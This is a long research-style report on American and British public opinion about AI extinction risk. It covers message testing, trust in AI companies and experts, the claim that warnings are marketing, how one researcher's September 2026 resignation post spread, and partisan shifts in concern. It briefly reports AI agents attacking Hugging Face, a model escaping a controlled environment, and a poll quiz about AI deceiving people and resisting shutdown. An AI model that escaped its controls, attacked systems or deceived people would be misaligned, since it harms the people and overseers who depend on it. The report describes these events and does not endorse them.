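Trippenbach and colleagues work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press for stronger rules on AI, and they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail. But they weren't neutral either, because their paper argues at length that campaigns about extinction don't work and presents the test as confirmation.

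The test measured which messages people preferred, and nobody in it signed a petition or called anyone. Because participants always compared messages with one another, the method can't show how much the losing theme would have moved people, if at all. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly chosen message could do the same to any theme.

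Even warnings about jobs, the theme that did best, may not lead people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The results of the message test and the headline experiments are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction changes what people believe, compared with reading nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several messages people find most compelling. A nurse could read about extinction, decide that AI is more dangerous than she had thought, and still choose a message about her children as the one that would make her call her senator. Polls show the same gap between believing in a risk and making it a priority. Both studies also found that present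 harms concern people more than extinction does. A direct test of mobilisation would give each message to a different random group and count how many people in each signed a real petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction fails as a message partly because nobody has experienced anything like it. They discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about nuclear war. They argue that viewers already knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. They say they have not tested this explanation on AI.

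There is some evidence that a real incident made warnings about AI more persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced these warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

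This was not a randomised experiment, and the August groups heard a script that had changed in other ways too. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so. A fair test would give each script to a random half of the same audience.

The July groups had already supported all six policies in the script, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So people who found the warning about extinction unconvincing still supported rules that would reduce the risk of it.

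## Whom people trust about AI risk

Many Americans fear AI and distrust the leaders of AI companies, although some of the best-known warnings come from those leaders. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents held both views.

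Pollsters use "trust" for three things. Trust in AI systems means expecting them to give accurate answers and behave as they should. Trust in the people who build and regulate AI means expecting them to do so responsibly. Trust in the people who inform the public means believing what they say about AI. A doctor might rely on an AI system to read X-rays, doubt that the company behind it cares about safety, and believe a professor who says the next version could be dangerous.

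### Trust in AI systems

Americans are more willing to rely on what AI systems produce than to let them act alone. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults. The survey asked about generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images.

| Generative AI systems... | Agreed |
|---|---|
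| are capable of producing reliable content | 48.8% |
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5% |
| are designed to operate with the public's best interest | 28.9% |
| can distinguish what is true and false | 25.6% |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3% |
| can distinguish what is right and wrong | 20.2% |

About a quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with most of these statements, so low agreement does not mean that everyone else distrusts AI. Fifty-three percent disagreed with the statement about decisions without supervision.

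People can distrust AI systems without fearing that AI will take over. Someone who thinks chatbots are too unreliable to book a flight may find it absurd that one could outwit humanity. The argument about losing control assumes AI that is very capable and has the wrong goals. A general question about trust doesn't separate doubts about ability from doubts about goals.

### Trust in companies and the government

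Quinnipiac's 74% consists of 45% who had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% who had "not so much". Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

The Pew Research Center asked narrower questions in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew asked about companies doing a particular job, while Quinnipiac asked about their leaders in general, so the gap between 59% and Quinnipiac's 74% does not show that trust fell over the summer, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Pew's figure for companies was also 59% in 2024.

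Although the total stayed steady, views changed within each party. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, shows the share with little or no confidence. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
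| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. Both parties' answers about the government changed as we would expect if people trusted a government more when their own side ran it, so these figures probably reflect views of the president as much as views of AI regulation.

### Trusted messengers

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked whom people would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The top choices included university AI researchers, AI researchers at non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), also from the institute, reports that 69% chose researchers or international bodies, while far fewer chose AI companies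 and their leaders.

One in five adults trusted nobody about AI risk. The share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 35% among those who had never used AI, and 26% among those who did best on a quiz about what AI can already do. Ignorance therefore doesn't fully explain why some people distrust every source. The quiz included questions on whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid a shutdown, so people who had followed the warnings had an advantage.

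The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. As a non-profit that argues with companies, it has an interest in a result that ranks non-profit researchers above them.

CARMA, a company that measures media coverage and advises public relations professionals, reached a similar result despite having very different interests. It analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators on AI in this coverage, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22% and academics 14%. People trusted academics most when forming an opinion about AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted groups. Nearly half trusted journalists.

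CARMA sells advice on communication, so it has a commercial reason to stress that the choice of messenger matters. The report is also careless in places. Its summary says that chief executives accounted for almost half of the commentators, but its own chart shows 30%. The survey asked about AI in general, and people who trust academics on AI at work may not trust them on extinction.

Still, a campaign group and a company that advises businesses are unlikely to share a motive for ranking academics above executives. Academics also scored well years before ChatGPT. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) describes an Oxford survey in which 50% of Americans trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military to do so. Surveys need to ask separately whom people trust to build AI and whom they trust about its risks, because people may want the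 military to have the best AI without regarding generals as the best guides to its dangers.

### How trust relates to worry

People who trust AI and the institutions around it tend to worry less about it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,099 American adults in mid-2023. Perceived risk was the average of answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that it may harm the respondent, that it may harm people in the United States, and that it may harm future generations. Perceived risk correlated at −0.43 with trust in AI technology, −0.39 with trust in AI companies and −0.31 with trust in governments.

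These correlations are stronger than most correlations between worry about AI and personality or media habits. But respondents agreed less with the statement about extinction than with the other three (an average of 3.86, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations), so the results are mainly about milder dangers.

Bullock and colleagues also examined support for slowing AI down. People who trusted government more tended to support a slowdown less (a correlation of −0.28). But when the researchers compared people with equal trust in companies and AI technology, those who trusted government more were slightly more supportive of a slowdown. The relationship reversed because people who trust one institution usually trust others, and people who trust AI companies see little need to restrain them. Among people who are equally suspicious of companies, it makes sense that those with more faith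 in government would want it to step in.

For *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 1,040 Britons and 2,195 Japanese adults in November 2024. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AI and how far they agreed that "AI scares me". For each additional point of fear, trust in AI was 0.16 points lower in Britain and 0.10 points lower in Japan, after adjusting for age, education, politics, optimism about AI and trust in other people and institutions. People who trusted university scientists or their government more also trusted AI more.

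People can trust scientists and still fear AI, so that last result does not mean that trusting scientists makes people calm. Britons trusted university scientists more than Japanese participants did (4.76 against 4.19), but they were more afraid of AI and trusted it less. In the Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues divided Americans into three groups by how much authority they gave science. In the group that gave science the least authority, 53% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% in the middle group and 48% in the group that gave science the most. Scientists disagree about AI, and what they say about it probably matters here.

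### Which causes which

Bullock and colleagues surveyed each person once, as did Pickering and colleagues, so neither study can show whether distrust causes worry. Both teams acknowledge that they could not test for cause and effect.

People may fear AI because they distrust the companies that build it, or they may distrust the companies because they fear AI. A general suspicion of powerful people, including conspiracy mentality, could also cause both.

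A single survey, such as the American one, cannot show whether trust in AI companies reduces worry about AI or worry reduces trust, however large its sample. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support banning advanced AI, but this link disappeared once Bullock and colleagues compared people who saw the same amount of risk. They suggest that trust in companies matters mostly through its effect on perceived risk. The link should disappear if they are right, but it should also disappear if worry comes first and causes both distrust of companies and support for a ban.

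Repeated surveys of the same people could show whether trust fell before worry rose. To test whether losing trust causes worry, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that a company had ignored its own safety tests and then compare how worried the two halves became.

### Why believe a warning from people one distrusts?

Part of the answer is that people can hear the warning from someone other than an executive. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both academics, have given it many times. Outside investigators also examined the Hugging Face attack, so nobody had to take an executive's word for the danger.

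Distrust can also make people worry. Someone who thinks AI companies are greedy and careless has more reason to expect a disaster than someone who thinks wise people are in charge. They could worry about human survival without believing anything Sam Altman or Dario Amodei says. This would fit Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans feared human misuse of AI than feared autonomous agents.

People can believe someone they otherwise distrust when he admits something against his own interests. If a car dealer says the brakes on one of his cars are dangerous, even a customer who thinks he is a liar will take the remark seriously, because the dealer could lose the sale by making it. Similarly, an AI executive who says that AI might kill everyone seems to be giving customers a reason to stay away and governments a reason to step in.

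In the focus groups from July 2026, liberals found warnings by Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Democrats had less confidence in AI companies than Republicans did in Pew's survey, so the warnings seem to have been more convincing to the side that trusted the companies less. But liberals were probably more worried about AI to begin with, which could explain the difference by itself.

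### How much a warning against interest is worth

Suppose 100 companies each sell a new technology, and ten of the technologies are dangerous. Five of those ten companies admit it. If a warning always hurts sales, companies with a safe product have no reason to give one, and perhaps one of the 90 does so by mistake. Five of the six warnings the public hears are then true, so a product that comes with a warning has an 83% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% for the average product.

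Now suppose that warnings help sales because they make a product sound powerful, so half of the companies with safe products give them too. The public hears 50 warnings, of which five are true. A product with a warning is still 10% likely to be dangerous, the same as a product without one.

The value of a warning therefore depends on how often a company would give it if there were no danger. False warnings are rarer when giving them harms the speaker's interests, so a warning that does so is good evidence that executives believe what they say, though they could still be mistaken. They know more than outsiders about what their systems can do today, but they have much less of an advantage in forecasting extinction.

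### The marketing charge

Critics say that warnings about extinction help AI companies. The idea is older than the current wave of alarm. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) referred to the industry's narrative that what it is building is "oh so powerful and therefore valuable".

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI by making it seem powerful: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that investors need to believe they are buying something extraordinary. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that stories of rogue agents bring press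 coverage and impress investors.

Neither Serazio nor the left-wing magazine Jacobin accuses the speakers of lying. Serazio writes that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) accepts that the researchers who gave the September warnings meant them. It borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that draws on exaggerated claims about a technology and spreads them. The article adds that companies can use the danger to justify continuing, by saying that someone less careful would otherwise build the technology first.

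AI executives also accuse one another of using fear as marketing. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing". Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to it too.

A reputation for caution may bring publicity. CARMA found that Anthropic's share of press coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, and concluded that the company's "good guy" image had helped it. But the rise followed Anthropic's disputes with the US government over export controls and military AI, so we can't attribute it to warnings about extinction, and more coverage doesn't necessarily mean more sales.

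### The reply to the critics

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the marketing story and two related ones "clearly false". One is that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. The other is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, such as rules that only the largest can afford to follow.

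Alexander first argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. In Field's smaller survey, academics were about as concerned as people in industry.

Some people have also given up money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected that refusing might cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up equity too when he left Anthropic. Giving up money is much better evidence of sincerity than an executive's speech, because a false warning would have cost Kokotajlo just as much as a true one.

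Alexander then shows that Amodei held these views before he had anything to gain from them. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired an adviser who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to prevent such a race. The adviser recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

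This is strong evidence that the warnings did not begin as a plot to sell AI. It is much weaker evidence against Serazio, who never said they did. A belief that Amodei formed in 2013 could still impress an investor in 2026. Similarly, the evidence about people who resigned shows what they believed, but not why the companies they left choose to publicise the danger.

Financial interests can also bias people towards dismissing AI risk. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A reader who discounts Amodei's warning because he sells AI should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason, and then look at what people who don't run AI companies think.

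### Evidence that would help decide

The charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing implies that a warning makes people value the product more. Researchers could test this by showing several hundred investors and business customers the same description of an AI system, with a warning from its maker added for a random half. If the warning raised the price people would pay, it would not be against the maker's interest, even if it was sincere. No such experiment appears to have been published.

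Existing studies give a mixed picture of how the general public would react to warnings about AI. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so warnings can make the technology seem more powerful. But when Hou and colleagues tested articles about catastrophic risks, the articles gave people a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, which is not what an advertisement would be expected to do. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. Companies seem to prefer reassurance when they pay to reach consumers, though they may say different things to investors.

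What executives say in private would also help show whether their public warnings are sincere. Internal messages mocking the danger would support the idea of a deliberate sales pitch. If executives were equally worried in private, the warnings would be sincere, as Amodei's record suggests his are. Support for binding rules is harder to interpret. According to Fortune, Altman acknowledged in 2023 that badly designed rules could favour big companies such as his. A company would be harder to accuse of marketing if it backed rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals, or held back a profitable model without announcing it.

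A separate experiment could show why the public believes the warnings. Researchers would give everyone the same warning but attribute it at random to the head of an AI company, a researcher who had resigned from one, or a university professor. They would also tell half of each group that the speaker stood to lose money by giving it. If people treat warnings as admissions, learning about the potential loss should make the warning more convincing, especially when it comes from an executive. If people fear AI mainly because they distrust the industry, neither the speaker's job nor the potential loss should make much difference.

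## How one researcher's resignation spread in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model first learns from huge amounts of data. Within days, his announcement had more than 100 million views by X's count. Two other researchers had left the same companies since 2024 with similar warnings, but far fewer people noticed.

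### The post and the replies

Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, and that people at Anthropic did but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

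Much of this was about his colleagues' beliefs, which he was in a good position to know. He had less to report about misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In the same post, he put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

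Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* that hundreds of people in the industry responded to the resignation. Many were alarmed and others had doubts. The investor Azeem Azhar proposed judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether it would list the risk in the document it must file before selling shares to the public. Politicians from both main American parties reacted within about two days.

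Coxon then told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, replied that nobody needed to worry about that scenario. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also defended Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Marcus thought that the posts usefully revealed what people inside the companies were thinking, and that journalists should separate this from Coxon's more speculative claims.

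On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had called for pacing AI development but said this did not mean halting the training of new models. By then, Coxon's first post had 169 million views.

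### How much further it went than earlier warnings

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. On 13 September, Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and 169 times as many as Sharma's.

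These figures count views, and X can count the same person more than once. Someone who scrolls past a post may also not read it. Huamani (2026) wrote in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the audience was probably smaller than that, though still far larger than for the other two.

Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views. Coxon's had 164,000 by 13 September, or about one for every 1,000 views. The lower rate suggests that Coxon's post spread so far because X showed it to many people, not because it had an unusual effect on each reader. It doesn't mean that Coxon was less convincing, since a post's repost rate usually falls once it reaches people who don't follow the subject, and the two counts cover different lengths of time.

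The three warnings also differed in content. Leike's best-known line was a complaint about one company's priorities, and Sharma's was vague about the peril. Coxon's warning makes a better headline because Coxon said that AI could kill everyone and gave a date.

### Why this resignation spread

paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because people who still worked at the AI companies confirmed it. After earlier resignations, their colleagues mostly kept quiet. A reader could dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, but could not so easily dismiss the head of alignment science at the company he had just left. Axios likewise considered the warning far more explosive once Hubinger had backed it.

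Hubinger's support must have mattered, at least for the press coverage. However, he may have replied partly because the post was already spreading, and measuring what his reply added would require an hour-by-hour count of views. Senior support also doesn't always produce this reaction. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, but the letter attracted much less attention. Its language was milder than Hubinger's, so what a senior person says may matter as much as their seniority.

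Coxon's financial sacrifice is a weaker explanation. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have become his to keep. This makes it harder to accuse him of promoting Anthropic for money, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he gave the interview the day after he resigned, and his post did not mention the shares. The post already had over 115 million views by the time Axios published its story. The sacrifice may have helped persuade people who looked into his resignation, but it can't explain why the post initially spread.

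Events during the summer had made a warning about superhuman AI easier to believe than in 2024 for people who followed the news. Leike and Sharma had resigned before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while Coxon cited the attack as a warning shot. The Next Web also reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a controlled environment in April, and that the White House forced two Anthropic models offline in June. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion.

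Most of the public had probably not followed news of these incidents. Few participants in Engagious's August focus groups had heard of the Hugging Face attack. The incidents are therefore more likely to have influenced journalists and people who already read about AI, who then passed Coxon's warning on to everyone else.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. When Leike resigned, few people were campaigning against them. Several polling and research groups found that American opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices.

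This anger has little to do with extinction. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre about three possible reasons for their opposition, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But someone angry with AI companies about an electricity bill may gladly share a post by a former employee who calls the companies reckless. So the backlash could have enlarged the audience for Coxon's warning without making anyone more likely to believe it.

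Preparation and luck probably helped too. paddo reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This gave the post a fast start. People who leave a company with a public message often arrange coverage in advance, and doing so doesn't make the message false. Small differences in timing or in who shares a post first can also decide whether X's recommendation system shows it to millions of strangers.

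With so few resignations to compare, nobody can calculate how much each cause contributed. The most plausible explanation is that the summer's incidents and the anger at AI companies created a large receptive audience, and that early coverage and Hubinger's reply brought the post to that audience. Even so, a similar post a month earlier or later might have had only a tenth as many views.

### How copying can outweigh evidence

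In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices because those choices seem to outweigh their own evidence. A simple model shows how a few early choices can determine what a very large crowd does.

In one thought experiment, people in a queue must each say whether a warning is true. At first, it is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three. They hear the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. They choose the answer that the evidence favours, and follow their own clue if the evidence is tied.

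The first person has only her own clue, so she follows it. If the second person's clue agrees with her choice, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied at one clue each, so he follows his own. The first two answers therefore always reveal the first two clues.

| First two answers | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone copies the right answer |
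| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone copies the wrong answer |
| One of each | 4/9 | The clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh |

If the first two people both say "true", the third should say "true" whatever her own clue is. Even if it points to "false", she has two clues for "true" and one for "false", so the warning is still twice as likely to be true as false. The fourth person knows she would have said "true" either way, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he also says "true" whatever his own clue is, as does everyone after him.

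When the first two answers differ, the next two people face the same three possibilities, and this repeats until a pair agrees. A pair is four times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one (4/9 against 1/9), so the cascade has a one in five chance of being wrong. It is also likely to start quickly, because the chance that no pair has agreed after ten people is less than 2%.

Each person in the queue is sensible to copy the crowd, because doing so makes them right 80% of the time, compared with 67% if they rely on their own clue. But copying wastes nearly all of the crowd's evidence, since the answers of a million people in the cascade contain no more evidence than those of the two who started it. If 101 people instead wrote down their clues in secret and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

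A wrong cascade is more likely when people know little. If each clue is right only 55% of the time, the chance of one rises to about 40%. Most people who saw Coxon's post had very little evidence of their own about superintelligence, so they would have been closer to this case.

A person with much better information can break a chain of copied answers. Someone whose clue is right nine times in ten should trust it over two earlier answers from ordinary people, and people later in the queue could learn from the disagreement. Hubinger is an expert on alignment, so his support was stronger evidence than another million reposts. But he and Coxon worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so his support was not fully independent.

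People on X could share the warning without deciding whether Coxon was right, and people also share posts to mock them. The model fits best where people took the warning seriously because it had many views. The view count mostly reflected what X had shown people and was very little evidence about AI.

### Repetition and availability cascades

In a 1999 paper, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different process, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When one person expresses a fear, others repeat it, and journalists report that everyone is talking about it. The fear then comes to mind more easily, so more people find it believable and pass it on.

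A woman might have seen Coxon's post on Tuesday, read about Hubinger's estimate on Wednesday, watched the interview with Anderson Cooper and then heard a colleague bring it up at lunch. All four would go back to two men at one company, but she could easily feel that warnings were coming from all sides. The danger would feel more real to her than it had on Monday, even though, unlike the people in the queue, she would not have weighed anyone's judgement against her own.

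Lichtenberg notes that an availability cascade can start from a true claim. Repetition makes a claim familiar whether or not there is good evidence for it, so true warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma or Geoffrey Hinton.

In the queue, right answers were four times as likely to take over as wrong ones, because the first people had some real evidence. But when repetition alone drives the spread, the claim that spreads most may just be the most vivid or frightening one.

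A third process may explain the behaviour of people inside the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the reaction to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people admit to a belief they already held because others have admitted to it. This is the reverse of the self-censorship loop. Nobody needs to change their mind, so the number of public statements can grow while answers to anonymous polls stay the same.

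### How far opinion moved

Shortly before and shortly after the resignation, Reuters/Ipsos asked Americans whether AI was having a positive or negative effect on society. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 36% said negative in August and 39% in September, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll ended 12 days after Coxon's post.

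The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the change between them is about 4.2 points, because both polls could be off. The true change was then probably between a fall of one point and a rise of seven, so the "new high" in the headline may be due to chance.

In Quinnipiac's polls, which cover a longer period, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% in both 2026 polls. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the 11-point rise from April 2025 is very unlikely to be chance. That rise came before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and opinion hardly moved over the six months that included both events.

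But neither question was about what Coxon had claimed. Reuters/Ipsos asked about the effect AI was already having, and Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives. A reader could become convinced by the post that superintelligence might kill them by 2030 and still say that AI helps them at work. The September polls that covered human survival, such as Politico's, have no matching results from August. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans about AI ending the human race since 2023, but the rise it found among liberals built up over three years and can't be attributed to one week.

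YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI. The rise could easily have begun much earlier. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Because so many people were already concerned, a new warning could raise the total only a little, so the share who are very concerned would better measure its effect.

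Older YouGov polls show that British opinion about extinction can change quickly. In 2016, only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) then found a sudden ten-point increase, after ChatGPT had become famous and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction risk. This makes it harder to argue that people ignore such warnings, although the poll can't separate the effect of the statement from that of using ChatGPT.

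No poll from October to December 2026 appears to have repeated these questions, so it is too early to say whether the resignation had a delayed effect. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns, particularly about privacy and trust.

### Attention without much change of belief

Public attention to warnings about AI risk certainly surged in September 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The evidence that more people came to believe the warnings is weak, although the polls can rule out only a large change in general opinion about AI.

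If one in 20 of the people who followed this news had come to think AI was harming society, and nobody had changed their mind in the other direction, the share saying so would have risen by about three and a half points. That is close to the rise Reuters/Ipsos found. A rise of that size is too small to distinguish from chance, but it would amount to about nine million American adults. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading five headlines about extinction only modestly changed what people thought AI could do, so a short post on X would probably not do much more.

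Attention to a risk can also change how people vote without changing how likely they think it is. Most of the voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's June poll did not put AI among their top issues. If Coxon's post made some of them think about the danger more often, they could become more willing to vote on it even if their estimate of the risk stayed the same. Repeating the poll's questions about extinction and top issues would show whether this has happened.

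Concern can also fade. Americans' worry about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, although the warnings of 2023 had come from more famous people than Coxon. Pollsters would have to ask again well into 2027 to find out whether the alarm of September 2026 lasted longer.

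## Concern among political parties and religious groups

In 2023, YouGov found that similar shares of American liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

These figures combine people who are very concerned with people who are somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In the first poll, 19% of Americans were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. More liberals now choose one of these two answers, but the rise doesn't show how many are seriously frightened.

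A difference between the parties had appeared by early 2026. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 American citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said yes. This nine-point gap is not directly comparable with the 17-point gap in September, because the earlier question did not name AI and many Democrats call themselves moderates rather than liberals.

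### Concern about AI in daily life

In Pew Research Center surveys in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025, about half of each party was more concerned than excited, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards. The table compares these results with YouGov's.

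| Group | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, more concerned than excited (Pew) | about 46% | 59% | 50% | – |
| Democrats, more concerned than excited (Pew) | 31% | 46% | 51% | – |
| Conservatives, concerned about the end of humanity (YouGov) | – | 45% | – | 44% |
| Liberals, concerned about the end of humanity (YouGov) | – | 42% | – | 61% |

Pew asked its question again in June 2026, when 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, but McClain and Park break the answers down by age, not by party. The national figure doesn't show whether the parties differ, because it would be about 52% if both parties were at 52% or if Democrats were at 60% and Republicans at 44%. Gottfried and colleagues give party figures for February 2026, but only for confidence in the government and in AI companies.

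### Why the two measures can differ

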